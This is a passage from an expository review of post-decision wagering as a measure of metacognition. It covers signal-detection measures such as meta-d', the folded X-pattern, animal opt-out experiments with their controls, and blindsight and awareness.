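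The bold and cautious subjects are both right 70% of the time, so their d' is 1.05 if neither favours one response. Meta-d' is 1.74 for the bold subject and 1.51 for the cautious one, which gives ratios to d' of 1.66 and 1.44. The bold subject's bets are therefore somewhat more informative under this model, although the two subjects' bets are equally informative by type 2 d'. Ratios above 1 mean that both subjects bet better than an ideal observer could with the evidence behind their choices. An ideal observer that bet high on 70% of its correct choices would also bet high on 47% of its errors, whereas the bold subject bets high on 30% of its errors.

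The ratio can exceed 1 if the subject keeps processing the evidence after choosing and notices some of its mistakes. It can also exceed 1 when trials of different difficulty are pooled. The subject that bet on difficulty alone, for example, would have a ratio of 1.8. An experimenter who finds a high ratio should therefore check how the trials were pooled before concluding that the subject has exceptional insight.

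A low ratio is also ambiguous. Fleming and Lau note that it could come from extra noise in the evidence used for the bet or from a betting threshold that varies from trial to trial. The assumption of equal widths can also fail. When a subject must say whether a signal was present, for instance, the signal may add variability of its own. Maniscalco and Lau, in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, address this case with a version of meta-d' that scores each answer separately. Separate scores can matter, as in Fleming and Dolan's word task, where people's bets were a poorer guide to their accuracy for non-words than for words.

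Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures, including meta-d' and the ratio, on six large sets of real confidence ratings. In one test, Rahnev made the ratings less accurate by lowering confidence by a point on some correct trials and raising it by a point on some errors. Every measure fell, as it should. Altering 2% of the trials in one data set lowered the average meta-d' from 1.14 to 0.98. But scores also fluctuate by chance, and when Rahnev calculated them from 50 trials at a time, this change lowered them by only about a third of a standard deviation, compared with a full standard deviation for 400 trials.

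Bias had only weak effects on the measures, but many depended strongly on task performance. Most also had poor test-retest reliability, so a person's score on one day did not predict their score on another well. Earlier studies that Rahnev reviews disagree about whether the ratio depends on performance. It seems safer to adjust the difficulty until everyone is about equally accurate, collect several hundred trials per person, and report the ratio together with the betting bias.

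### More than two stakes

When the only stakes are high and low, a subject who is guessing and one who has just realised it pressed the wrong key both bet low. A scale with more steps can distinguish them if its lowest steps reward recognising an error. The table shows invented results for a subject who again makes 140 correct choices and 60 errors, and bets on a six-step scale where each step earns points.

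| Step | Points if correct | Points if wrong | Best when confidence is | Correct choices | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 0 | above 0.83 | 65 | 3 | 96% |
| 5 | 14 | 5 | 0.67 to 0.83 | 39 | 11 | 78% |
| 4 | 12 | 9 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 21 | 14 | 60% |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 0.33 to 0.50 | 10 | 13 | 43% |
| 2 | 5 | 14 | 0.17 to 0.33 | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| 1 | 0 | 15 | below 0.17 | 1 | 9 | 10% |

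A subject who is unsure does best by choosing step 3 or 4, and one who is sure of a mistake does best by choosing step 1. If the scale stopped at "unsure", the bottom three steps would merge into one group of 47 trials with 32% correct, and the nine errors that the subject had confidently recognised could not be told apart from the rest. In a task with two answers, confidence below 0.5 means that the subject would now choose the other answer. Frequent and accurate use of the bottom steps therefore suggests that the subject received more information after deciding.

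To score such a scale, the experimenter splits it in two at each step in turn. Counting only step 6 as a high bet gives a type 2 hit rate of 0.46 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Counting steps 5 and 6 gives 0.74 and 0.23, and so on down the scale. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each split and joining the points gives the type 2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly picked correct choice carries a higher bet than a randomly picked error, with ties counting half. An area of 0.5 means the bets carry no information about which choices were correct, and an area of 1 means they separate correct choices from errors perfectly. In this example, the area is 0.83.

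The area uses only the rank order of the bets, so it suits waiting times as well as stakes, and researchers also apply it to the confidence of language models. It doesn't assume bell-shaped distributions, and in theory it doesn't depend on how readily a subject bets high overall, but it still rises with success on the primary task.

Confidence ratings can separate correct answers from errors perfectly and still be far too high. Fleming and Lau describe a subject who gets only 60% of answers right but rates every correct answer as 90% likely to be right and every error as 80% likely. The six-step scale can reveal such overconfidence because its payoffs tie each step to a range of probabilities, but only if the subject understands the payoffs and wants as many points as possible.

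### Three patterns to look for

A good score shows that the bets carry information about accuracy, but not that they follow confidence defined as a probability. In *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence*, Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs prove the three patterns that Sanders had derived from this definition: accuracy rises with confidence, it does so even when difficulty is equal, and easier stimuli raise confidence in correct choices but lower it in errors. Researchers call the third pattern the folded X-pattern because its two lines spread apart on a graph like half of an X.

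The first two patterns hold whatever form the noise takes. The third arises because noise seldom pushes strong evidence far past the criterion, so the evidence in easy trials that end in error lies close to the criterion. A subject that doesn't know how hard each trial is can judge its confidence only by the distance between the evidence and the criterion, so it should be least confident in these errors.

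The next table shows this calculation for three equally common strengths of motion, mixed at random. The distance is the average for errors, in standard deviations. The last two columns give an ideal observer's estimate of the chance of being correct, given evidence at that distance.

| Motion | Accuracy | Average distance past the criterion on errors | Confidence if difficulty is unknown | Confidence if difficulty is known |
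|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (d' = 1) | 69% | 0.64 | 74% | 65% |
| Medium (d' = 2) | 84% | 0.53 | 70% | 74% |
| Strong (d' = 4) | 98% | 0.37 | 65% | 82% |

In the last column the pattern reverses. Confidence in errors rises as the task gets easier, because a subject who knows that the motion is strong also knows that even a little evidence is trustworthy. Hangya and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires the same evidence always to produce the same confidence. That condition fails when the experimenter groups trials by difficulty and the subject can learn what to expect.

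Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, show that mixing the trials may not be enough. People can often see that a picture is faint or brief, whatever it depicts. In their simulations, an observer with reliable cues like these became more confident as the stimuli got easier, whether its choices were right or wrong. Its confidence also predicted its accuracy better than confidence that ignored the cues. So a subject can fail the test because it estimates its chances of being right unusually well.

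Timing can also reverse the pattern, as it did for Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch's monkeys. Van den Berg and colleagues argue that confidence in errors rises because strong motion produces fast choices, including wrong ones, and fast choices feel more certain.

The folded X often appears when subjects rate their confidence after the evidence has stopped. In *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence*, Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs had five people judge which ear was receiving faster clicks and rate their confidence from 1 to 5, for 22,427 trials. Another 27 people judged which of two countries had more inhabitants. All three patterns appeared in both tasks. But confidence in errors can fall only slightly as the task gets easier. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, sixty people's average confidence in correct answers rose from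 3.39 on the difficult condition to 3.66 on the easy one, while their confidence in errors fell from 2.74 to 2.68. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* reports that people's confidence in wrong answers rose again on the easiest quarter of the questions.

Hangya and colleagues also derive that confidence should average 75% on trials where the stimulus favours neither answer, even though accuracy is 50%, if difficulty varies evenly from impossible to so easy that errors are rare. The subject can't tell that a trial is impossible, and noise often looks like real evidence. High confidence on the hardest trials therefore doesn't prove overconfidence. Rausch and Zehetleitner add that average confidence on impossible trials falls below 75% when the experiment uses only a few levels of difficulty, as most do.

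The folded X doesn't show how the subject arrived at its confidence either. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* reproduces it with three models, including one where choice and confidence use the same evidence and others where they use separate samples. A subject that only estimates difficulty may also produce it. The pattern is most useful for checking a model whose assumptions match the task, and its absence alone isn't a good reason to reject a set of bets.

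### Confidence without a right answer

All these scores depend on marking each choice right or wrong, which is impossible when someone chooses between £20 today and £30 in a month. In *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making*, Plate, Govil and colleagues (2025) therefore treat confidence as an estimate of how likely the person is to make the same choice again.

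The researchers gave 128 people online tasks in which they chose between sooner and later payments, chose between certain payments and lotteries, and judged the tilt of a pattern. For the first two tasks, the researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much every option was worth to that person. The difference in value between the options then has the same role as motion evidence in the dots task. Suppose the later payment is worth £5 more to someone than the earlier one, and their judgment of that difference varies with a standard deviation of £5. They would pick the later payment about 84% of the time.

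In the model, confidence depends on the judged difference divided by the person's own estimate of this variability, and that estimate is uncertain. If it varies between £2.50 and £10, the same £5 difference will sometimes look like two standard deviations and sometimes like half of one, so confidence will change even though the choice is equally repeatable each time. Plate and colleagues call the spread of these estimates meta-uncertainty. The larger it is, the less we can tell from the ratings about how reliable the person's choices are. The researchers use it in place of type 2 sensitivity and calculate it without a table of hits and false alarms.

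Scoring a bet as a forecast of the person's next choice, rather than as a judgment of correctness, matters even when there is a right answer. A person with a strong bias towards "right" might call weak leftward motion "right" nine times out of ten. A high bet on that answer is a type 2 false alarm and counts against the person's sensitivity, but it is an excellent forecast of what they would choose next time. Plate and colleagues argue that people's confidence reports generally fit the forecast reading better. However, an experimenter who pays for correct answers gives people a reason to bet on correctness, and should score their bets that way.

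People's meta-uncertainty was similar across the two tasks about money, but less similar between those tasks and the visual one, which also used a different way of reporting confidence. In Rahnev's comparison of 17 measures, meta-uncertainty was the least precise, with a little over half the average precision of the others. Plate and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating everyone's values together, so that data from the whole group help make up for the small number of trials from each person.

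Their ratings on the money tasks were also not wagers, since nothing depended on them. To turn them into wagers, an experimenter would have to repeat each offer later and pay for matching answers, but people could then win by remembering their first choices.

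## Simpler explanations of animal opt-outs and the controls against them

An animal can bet well without knowing anything about its own mind. It may have learned to avoid sounds or pictures that tend to go unrewarded. Psychologists have argued about this mostly over opt-out tasks, which experimenters have tried on many species.

### Declining a test

In 1995 Smith and colleagues had a dolphin press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it escape into an easier trial. The dolphin used this paddle mainly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which it could barely tell from the 2,100 hertz tone, and people with the same options behaved almost identically. Discover's *Monkeys show they know what they know* describes a memory task that Smith's team later gave two rhesus monkeys. The monkeys saw a series of pictures followed by a single picture, and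 could respond that it had been in the series, that it hadn't, or that they didn't know. Like people, they used "don't know" most for pictures from the middle of the series, which are the hardest to remember.

Hampton designed a stricter memory test in 2001, which *Play It Again* (Foote, 2010) describes. A rhesus monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose between two icons. One led to a test in which the monkey had to find the original among four pictures to earn a peanut. The other let it decline the test for a less attractive reward. It had to choose before it saw the four pictures. On some trials it had no choice and had to take the test.

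If the monkeys could tell whether they remembered the picture, they should have been more accurate on the tests they chose than on the tests they were forced to take. This difference, called the chosen-forced advantage, has become the standard evidence in the field, and Hampton's monkeys showed it. As the delay grew, they remembered less and declined more often, but they still did well on the tests they chose. Hampton also included trials with no picture to remember. From the first session, the monkeys declined these more often than normal trials, so they had little time to learn what rewards to expect from them.

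Foote and Crystal adapted the method for rats in 2007. A rat heard a burst of noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds, then poked its nose into one of two holes. One hole led to a test, in which the rat pressed one lever if the noise had been short and another if it had been long. The other let it decline the test. According to Crystal (2019), a correct answer earned six pellets, a wrong answer earned nothing and declining earned three. On a third of trials the rat had to take the test. The rats declined more often as the durations got harder to classify. Their accuracy also fell with difficulty, and fell further on forced tests than on chosen ones.

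The rats got three pellets for declining and six for a correct choice, which put the betting threshold at 0.5. A rat that guesses between two levers is right half the time, so a rat that wants as many pellets as possible never gains by declining. This may be why only three of the eight rats used the option. Those three may have disliked risk. If the value of pellets grows with the square root of their number, the threshold is 0.71, and declining the hardest durations makes sense.

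### Pigeons, crows and bees

In 2008 Sutton and Shettleworth gave pigeons a memory task like Hampton's and found no sign that the birds knew when they had forgotten. *Uncertainty monitoring and information seeking in non-primate animals* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) combined 11 opt-out studies covering 55 animals of four kinds. The chosen-forced advantage averaged 6 percentage points across these studies (95% confidence interval 3 to 9). The animals also declined the hardest tests more often than the easiest ones, by 30 percentage points.

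| Animal | Studies | Chosen-forced advantage, in points (95% interval) | Extra tests declined at the hardest level, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 5 (4 for tests declined) | 10.4 (5.2 to 15.5) | 29 |
| Honeybees | 1 | 8.1 (−3.2 to 19.4) | 13 |
| Pigeons | 4 | 2.5 (−2.8 to 7.8) | 30 |
| Large-billed crows | 1 | 1.0 (−9.2 to 11.2) | 38 |

Pigeons avoided hard tests about as much as rats did, but gained little or no accuracy by doing so. An animal that has learned which stimuli are difficult would behave like this, because at each level of difficulty it would decline trials regardless of whether it was likely to answer correctly. But the differences between the species in accuracy gained were not statistically significant, so these data can't establish that rats have an ability pigeons lack.

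Qu and colleagues also averaged the two measures into a composite score. It was positive in nearly every study, and they conclude that these species can monitor uncertainty. That conclusion seems too strong, because a rule of avoiding difficult stimuli raises the composite without producing any chosen-forced advantage. The advantage is therefore better evidence than the composite, but it isn't decisive, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude simpler mechanisms.

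### Four explanations without self-monitoring

A rat may treat medium-length sounds as a third category. It would press one lever after short sounds, press the other after long sounds, and use the hole for declining the test after sounds of about four seconds. Putanumonit's *Metacognition in the rat (n.)* (2022), a blog post, applies this rule to the three rats that declined tests.

Such a rule can improve the rat's accuracy even among sounds of the same length, because the rat acts on how long a sound seemed to last, which varies from trial to trial. Suppose its estimates vary by about 20%, and it declines whenever a sound seems to last between 3.6 and 4.4 seconds. If the actual length is 3.6 seconds, the rat would be right 69% of the time on forced tests. With the option to decline, it would decline about a third of these tests and be right on 76% of the rest. If the actual length is 2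 seconds, it would almost never decline or err. A rule about sounds therefore reproduces both of Foote and Crystal's results. Similarly, Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys were more accurate after refusing a sure bet, which shows that they weren't following a rule based on the actual difficulty of the display, but they could have been following one based on how the display seemed.

Alternatively, the animal may track the payoffs of each response. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, modeled this using only noisy perception and payoffs. At each perceived value of the stimulus, their model picks the response with the best expected payoff, and declining is one of the responses. In most of the tasks they examined, the model declined more often on hard trials and showed a chosen-forced advantage. Le Pelley argued in 2012 that simple reinforcement learning also explains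 monkeys' uncertainty responses. Unlike a fixed category of middling stimuli, these models adjust when the payoffs change, so they predict that an animal will decline more often after the experimenter increases the penalty for errors.

The rewards for declining may also have a simpler effect. In 2008 Smith and colleagues, who had run many of the original experiments, published a model in which an animal makes whichever response it has the strongest tendency to make. Training with clear examples builds a strong tendency to respond "short" to very short sounds and "long" to very long ones, and each tendency weakens as sounds become less like the examples. Because declining always brings food, the animal also develops a weak tendency to decline, which is the same for every sound. In the model, it declines when its tendencies to respond "short" and "long" are both weaker than that.

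Suppose the tendency to respond "short" has a strength of 1 for the shortest of eight sounds and loses a third of its strength with each step, falling to 0.44 by the third sound, 0.30 by the fourth and 0.20 by the fifth. The tendency to respond "long" mirrors it from the other end. If the tendency to decline has a constant strength of 0.35, it is the strongest of the three only when a sound seems like the fourth or fifth. Smith and colleagues showed by simulation that this model, which never estimates the chance of being right, is enough to produce a chosen-forced advantage that grows with difficulty.

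The fourth explanation is that the animal notices its own behaviour. Smith's dolphin slowed down and wavered between the paddles when the tone was close to 2,100 hertz. An animal could learn that after it hesitates, the third paddle brings more reward than the other two. This explanation is hard to exclude, because hesitation accompanies difficulty in almost any task. An animal that had learned to use hesitation as a cue could also do so with pictures it had never seen. It would be monitoring its own movements rather than its memory or perception.

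Insabato, Pannunzi and Deco (2016), in *Neural correlates of metacognition*, extend these criticisms to post-decision wagering, arguing that an animal could pass by learning which movement to make in response to each sensation. A simple model of a choice among several options also reproduces the neural activity recorded during an opt-out task. They reason that if almost any animal could pass, passing can't show whether all animals are metacognitive or the task is unsuitable.

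A 2009 journal volume covered several sides of the dispute. Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, concluded that existing standards of evidence were inadequate because low-level mechanisms could explain the data. Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, agreed that many demonstrations didn't require introspection. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, replied that associative mechanisms are a poor explanation for some of the most important results. They and others rely on results from experiments designed to rule out one or more of the simpler explanations.

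### Moving to a new task

If an animal has only learned to decline four-second sounds, that rule should not help it with photographs. In 2007, Kornell, Son and Terrace tested this kind of transfer in rhesus monkeys that had learned to bet on perceptual judgements and then had to bet on their memory. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* (Eaton and colleagues, 2020) describes the memory task. A monkey saw six pictures, then nine pictures together, and had to touch the one it had seen before. It then chose one of two icons. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the low-confidence icon always brought a small reward. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

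In another experiment, Kornell and colleagues let their monkeys ask for hints while learning the order in which to touch a set of pictures. The monkeys asked less often as they learned. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* describes a similar switch between tasks. Those monkeys had learned to decline tests when judging arc lengths, and were then given the same option when remembering which of two events came first.

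Success in a new task is strong evidence against a rule tied to particular stimuli, but weaker evidence against the other explanations, because an animal will also hesitate and have weak tendencies to respond in a new task.

Some other species can also transfer the response, though less consistently. Qu and colleagues report that five of six pigeons and two of three bantams in one study extended their uncertainty responses to new stimuli at least once. Four of ten honeybees used the opt-out in a new task. Extending a response at least once is easy for an animal that has several opportunities, and a new stimulus can resemble an old one, so the monkeys' move from perception to memory is a tougher test.

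### Delaying the feedback

In a 2006 experiment, Smith and colleagues gave monkeys feedback only after each block of four trials, to weaken the link between a response and its reward. The rewards came first and the penalties followed, regardless of the order of the trials that earned them, so a monkey could not see directly which answer had been wrong. One of the monkeys still used the uncertainty response for the hardest displays.

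Delayed feedback slows this kind of learning without preventing it. Suppose a monkey is right half the time on a middling display and 80% of the time on the other three trials in a block. A correct answer to the middling display still adds one reward to the block's total, so its average effect is the same as with immediate feedback, and the other trials only add noise. If the monkey remembers what it did and gives each response some credit for the total, it needs about three times as many trials as with immediate feedback to learn the value of that response equally well. Monkeys in these experiments complete thousands of trials, so Le Pelley's reinforcement account is still possible, though it has to assume a longer memory for responses.

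### Testing memory before the answers appear

Hampton's design addresses more of the simpler explanations than delayed feedback does. The monkey decides whether to take the test before the four pictures appear, so its decision can't depend on a middling stimulus on the screen, on wavering between the pictures, or on how strongly it tends to touch one of them. The monkey could use the length of the delay as a cue to decline, but that wouldn't explain why it does better on chosen tests than on forced tests after the same delay.

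The remaining explanation is that the monkey responds to the strength of its memory, having learned that weak memories lead to few peanuts. This is still learning by association, but the cue is one of the monkey's own mental states. By this report's definition, using such a cue to guide behaviour is metacognition. Hampton's view seems to have become more definite over the years. Hampton (2019) writes that monkeys are sometimes metacognitive and that some of their metacognition appears to depend on introspection.

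*Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, reports that later experiments with rhesus monkeys confirmed the pattern. The monkeys declined more tests after long delays and when there had been no picture to remember. Animals other than primates have done less well in memory tests, the design that excludes the most alternative explanations. In Qu and colleagues' analysis, the chosen-forced advantage was 8.8 points in perceptual tasks but only 1.8 points in memory tasks, and the interval for memory included zero.

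### Repeating the same stimulus

An experimenter can also show the same stimulus repeatedly. Kiani and Shadlen did this with dot sequences, and accuracy was still higher when the animals refused the sure bet. Repeating the stimulus excludes any rule based on the physical display, but not one based on how the display seemed to the animal, which can change from trial to trial.

Foote trained rats to classify sounds. On some trials the rat had to answer at once, on some it had to hear the sound again first, and on others it could choose. If rats ask for a repeat when they know they are in a poor state to answer, their accuracy on difficult sounds should be lower after chosen repeats than after forced ones. Foote found this pattern and, after simulating the response-strength model, concluded that only metacognition predicts it.

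That conclusion holds only if a rat without metacognition ignores its first impression when it judges the second sound. It could instead combine the two impressions. In the earlier example, the sound lasts 3.6 seconds, the rat's estimates vary by 20%, and the rat asks for a repeat when the sound seems middling. If it averages both impressions, it would be right 76% of the time after a forced repeat and 70% after a chosen one. It does worse after chosen repeats because its first impression was always middling, which adds little information. This rule can therefore produce the same pattern without metacognition.

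### Betting after the answer

In an ordinary opt-out task, declining competes with the answers, so an animal may decline only because its tendency to give any of them is weak. Having the animal bet after it answers removes this competition. In 2005, Shields and colleagues had people and rhesus monkeys judge a display and then choose how much to risk on the judgement. Both species tended to risk less on judgements they found difficult. Kornell and colleagues also presented their betting icons after the answer, so their experiment combined this control with transfer to a new task.

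Insabato and colleagues are right that a learned link between sensations and bets could still produce these results. But a link between the physical display and the bet would not explain the behavior of Middlebrooks and Sommer's monkeys, whose bets followed accuracy even among equally difficult trials. The bet has to depend on the animal's impression of the display, or on what the animal did with it.

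Hesitation remains a possible cue, because the animal bets after choosing and could have noticed how long the choice took. An experimenter can check whether the bets still predict accuracy among choices that took equally long. Stolyarova and colleagues' rats are very unlikely to have relied on their response times alone, because their waiting times predicted accuracy much better than their response times did.

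### A checklist

An experimenter can use the table to choose controls before collecting any data.

| Simpler explanation | Controls | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The animal declines certain middling stimuli | A new task, identical stimuli, or a memory test accepted before the answers appear | Not for rhesus monkeys as a rule about the physical stimulus; it remains possible for most other species |
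| The animal declines whatever has paid badly | Delayed feedback, together with a new task | Yes, if the animal can learn what its own impressions or memories are worth |
| Declining wins because the answers are weak | A decision before the answers appear, or a bet after the answer | Not in these designs; it does when all the options appear together |
| The animal notices its own hesitation | A decision before the answers appear, or a comparison of choices that took equally long | Often, when the bet comes after the answer |
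| The animal is uncertain about the world and not about itself | None of the above | Yes |

No single experiment addresses every explanation in the table. A study that combined Hampton's early decision with a new task and delayed feedback would make the first four explanations unlikely. Every opt-out design should include forced tests, because researchers can't calculate the chosen-forced advantage without them.

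The last row is the position of the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argued in 2008 that an animal can have degrees of belief and act on them without representing its own mind. Suppose a rat is unsure about a sound and believes, with a strength of 0.55, that it was short. That belief and a desire for food are enough to make the rat prefer a sure reward. A person who thinks it might rain can likewise take an umbrella without thinking about their own beliefs.

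Bets can still measure confidence if this argument is right, because a degree of belief that the sound was short is also an estimate of the chance that "short" is the right answer. But the argument casts doubt on the step from confidence to metacognition, and more opt-out experiments are unlikely to settle the matter. Even in Hampton's memory test, Carruthers could say that the monkey has a low expectation of a peanut, which is a belief about peanuts. However, after the same delay, a remembered picture differs from a forgotten one only in the state of the monkey's memory, so something in the monkey has to respond to that state. Whether this is metacognition depends on whether the word requires a concept of one's own mind or only a response to what is happening in it.

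Looking for information raises the same dispute. Apes often peer into tubes before choosing one if they didn't see where the food went. Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025), in *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, cite Carruthers and Williams for the view that this could be a simple response to uncertainty. Jordan and colleagues suggest looking at where an animal searches. An animal that checks above or below a cup, depending on which fact it lacks, seems to know what it is missing, whereas one that just follows a routine until it finds food should search in much the same way each time.

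Insabato and colleagues recommend using better-defined concepts until a suitable test of metacognition exists. Jozefowiez and colleagues would rather build and compare models of the behaviour than keep refining the criteria for a concept they consider ill-defined. Comparing models seems more productive, because the models make different predictions about accuracy and feedback, while the definition of metacognition makes none until someone turns it into a model.

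### Jays and shuffled cups

Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, tested the opt-out in birds that hide food and have to find it again. The experimenter put a jay's favourite food under one of two red cups and shuffled the cups with either one move or three or four. The jay could then lift a red cup or a blue one that always held its second-favourite food. Seven jays completed the experiment.

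On trials with one move, every bird found the food more often than chance, on 76% to 95% of trials. On the harder trials, three of the jays chose the blue cup more than 70% of the time. When these three lifted a red cup, they were right 80% to 83% of the time, compared with 34% to 64% for the other four.

Loconsole and colleagues counted a bird as opting out only if it chose the blue cup significantly more than half the time. This criterion measures how much a bird prefers the blue cup, so it misses some birds that chose the cup more often when the task was hard. Chinook went from 7% on easy trials to 43% on hard ones, and Stuka went from 11% to 37%. Six of the seven jays opted out noticeably more when the task was hard, but only the three that opted out most often were reliably right on the hard trials they accepted.

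Loconsole and colleagues argue that if those three birds had relied on a simple cue, such as the number or duration of the shuffles, they would have done no better than chance on the hard trials they accepted. But there were no forced tests. The blue cup was present on every test trial, so nobody knows how accurate these birds would have been without it. They may just have been good at following cups. A jay that could follow the food on 80% of hard trials, but had learned to take the blue cup after most long shuffles, would produce the same results.

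The figures also rest on few trials. Jaylo, one of the three birds, declined 75% of 44 hard trials, so its 82% accuracy comes from 9 correct choices out of 11. A bird might also keep its eyes on the baited cup and lift whichever cup it is looking at, turning to the blue one when it loses track. That would be sensible, but it requires no judgement about memory. Adding forced tests and hiding the cups for a few seconds before the choice would address both problems.

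### Skill against chance in macaques

In *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, published in May 2026, Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues replaced the sure bet with a gamble. Four macaques each chose between two patches of moving dots on every trial. In the white patch, between 3% and 75% of the dots moved together, and a correct judgement of their direction always earned juice, so the reward depended on the monkey's skill. In the blue patch, all the dots moved together, which made the judgement easy, but whether a correct answer earned juice was left to chance, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 shown by the number of blue dots.

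The monkey first chose a patch. The patch then rotated by 90 degrees one way or the other, and the monkey judged whether its dots were moving left or right. Because of the rotation, the monkey couldn't work out the answer while choosing. A monkey that wants the most juice should choose the white patch whenever its own chance of judging the motion correctly is higher than the chance shown by the blue patch. Both options are uncertain, as in the no-loss gamble, so a dislike of uncertain rewards can't by itself explain the choice.

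Over 48 sessions, the monkeys generally chose the white patch more often when its motion was clearer and when the blue patch offered a lower chance of juice. All four chose it more often when it was the better option, but for one of them, clearer motion did not on average make it more attractive. When Miyamoto and colleagues looked only at patches with at least 25% of the dots moving together, clearer motion had a positive effect in all four. They conclude that macaques can predict their own success when a task is fairly easy. The restriction is reasonable, but they introduced it after seeing the weak result, so the finding should be confirmed in another group of monkeys. Across all trials, the monkeys gave their own chance of success less weight than the chance shown by the blue dots, while 23 people weighed the two about equally.

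A monkey could also have learned from past rewards how often each level of motion leads to juice. To test for this, Miyamoto and colleagues compared the monkeys' accuracy on white patches with equally clear motion, chosen over blue patches that offered either a high or a low chance of juice. A monkey should turn down a high chance only when it is especially sure of itself. The monkeys did judge the motion more accurately after turning down the better offers, although the effect was modest. Learned success rates can't explain this difference, because they would be the same for every patch with that level of motion.

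Miyamoto and colleagues think that only a trial-by-trial assessment of the monkeys' own performance can explain the result, but other explanations seem possible. By chance, a patch can contain clearer motion than others with the same percentage of coherent dots, which would make it both more attractive and easier to judge. Repeating identical displays, as Kiani and Shadlen did, would rule this out. Monkeys may also choose the harder task when they are alert. The researchers found that monkeys' overall willingness to take the white patch in a session didn't predict this improvement, but alertness can change within a session.

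Brain scans linked the two kinds of estimate to different parts of the prefrontal cortex. Activity in area 45a followed the monkey's chance of success on the white patch, and activity in area 47/12o followed the chance shown by the blue dots. The researchers then used focused ultrasound to disrupt each area in three of the monkeys, over 80 sessions, including controls.

After disruption of area 45a, the chance of success no longer attracted the monkeys to the white patch, and they tended to avoid it even when its motion was clear. After disruption of area 47/12o, the chance shown by the blue dots influenced their choices less. The monkeys had become worse at deciding when to take on the task, but neither treatment changed how accurately they judged the motion once they had chosen a patch.

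The two areas differed strongly when the monkeys chose between skill and chance, but less when they chose between two blue patches, which should depend only on area 47/12o. Disrupting area 47/12o made these choices worse than in the control sessions, but not significantly worse than disrupting area 45a did. Oddly, disrupting area 45a reversed the effect of clear motion instead of only removing it, as might be expected. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that without a reliable estimate of their chances, the monkeys became averse to the white patch. The experiment gives good evidence that the brain treats the two kinds of probability differently. But it doesn't show whether area 45a holds an estimate of the monkey's own ability or a learned value for motion of a certain clarity, because the two rise together in this task.

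## Whether good betting shows conscious awareness

The dispute about animals is over whether a bet requires any knowledge of one's own mind. Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey hoped that people's bets would show whether they are conscious of the knowledge behind their decisions. In 2007 they reported three experiments in which people decided well but bet badly, and proposed post-decision wagering as an objective measure of awareness.

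### Deciding well and betting badly

The first experiment tested GY, a man with blindsight, the ability to respond correctly to things one reports not seeing. A car accident had damaged GY's visual cortex, and he reported no vision in the right half of his visual field. Dobbs, Koch and Preuschoff report in *Betting on Consciousness* that he judged whether a small, faint grating had appeared there and was right on 70% of trials, when guessing would have given 50%. Yet he bet high on only 48% of his correct judgements.

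GY also did a task in which he located a stimulus. The second experiment used an artificial grammar task like the one in Dienes and Seth's later study, with a bet after each answer. The experimenters later told people the rules and tested them again, showing the strings for less time so that accuracy would not rise. In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) give the percentage of trials with each combination of choice and bet, and the table below is based on those percentages. For the condition with known rules, they extrapolated the percentages from one of the original study's graphs.

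| Condition | Correct | High bets overall | High bets after correct choices | High bets after wrong choices | Correct when betting low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GY locating faint stimuli | 74% | 18% | 16% | 23% | 76% |
| GY locating stronger stimuli | 90% | 74% | 80% | 20% | 69% |
| Grammar, rules unknown | 81% | 43% | 45% | 33% | 77% |
| Grammar, rules known | 73% | 61% | 73% | 27% | 51% |

With faint stimuli, GY bet high slightly less often when he was right than when he was wrong. With stronger stimuli, he bet high four times as often when he was right as when he was wrong. Until they knew the rules, people in the grammar task bet high only a little more often on correct answers than on errors.

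The third experiment used the Iowa gambling task, in which people repeatedly take a card from one of four decks and win or lose pretend money. Two decks make money in the long run and two lose it, which people have to discover by playing. Here they also bet high or low on each card before turning it over. They learned to favour the good decks, but usually took at least 30 more cards from them before betting boldly. In a second version, the experimenters paused the game every tenth trial to ask detailed questions, such as how much ten cards from a given deck would win on average. These people began to bet well at about the same time as they began to choose the good decks.

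Persaud, McLeod and Cowey reason that someone who wants to win money and knows that a decision is probably right should bet high on it. They infer that if a person's decisions are better than chance but their bets don't take advantage of this, the person has knowledge that they do not know they have. Persaud told Scientific American that the tasks had "performance without awareness" in common.

Researchers use two criteria to judge from bets whether knowledge is unconscious. Under the guessing criterion, knowledge is unconscious if people are right more often than chance when they bet low. Under the zero-correlation criterion, it is unconscious if bets are unrelated to accuracy. The two criteria can give different results. Before people knew the grammar, 77% of their low bets were on correct answers, so they had unconscious knowledge by the guessing criterion. But 85% of their high bets were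 on correct answers, so Dienes and Seth conclude that some of their knowledge was conscious by the zero-correlation criterion.

The guessing criterion also gives an odd result for GY. When the stimuli were strong and he bet well, he was still right on 69% of his low bets. If there were only two possible positions, guessing would have made him right 50% of the time, so by this criterion he had unconscious knowledge even with strong stimuli. It seems more likely that he sometimes bet low on decisions he was moderately sure of.

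### Why ask for a bet?

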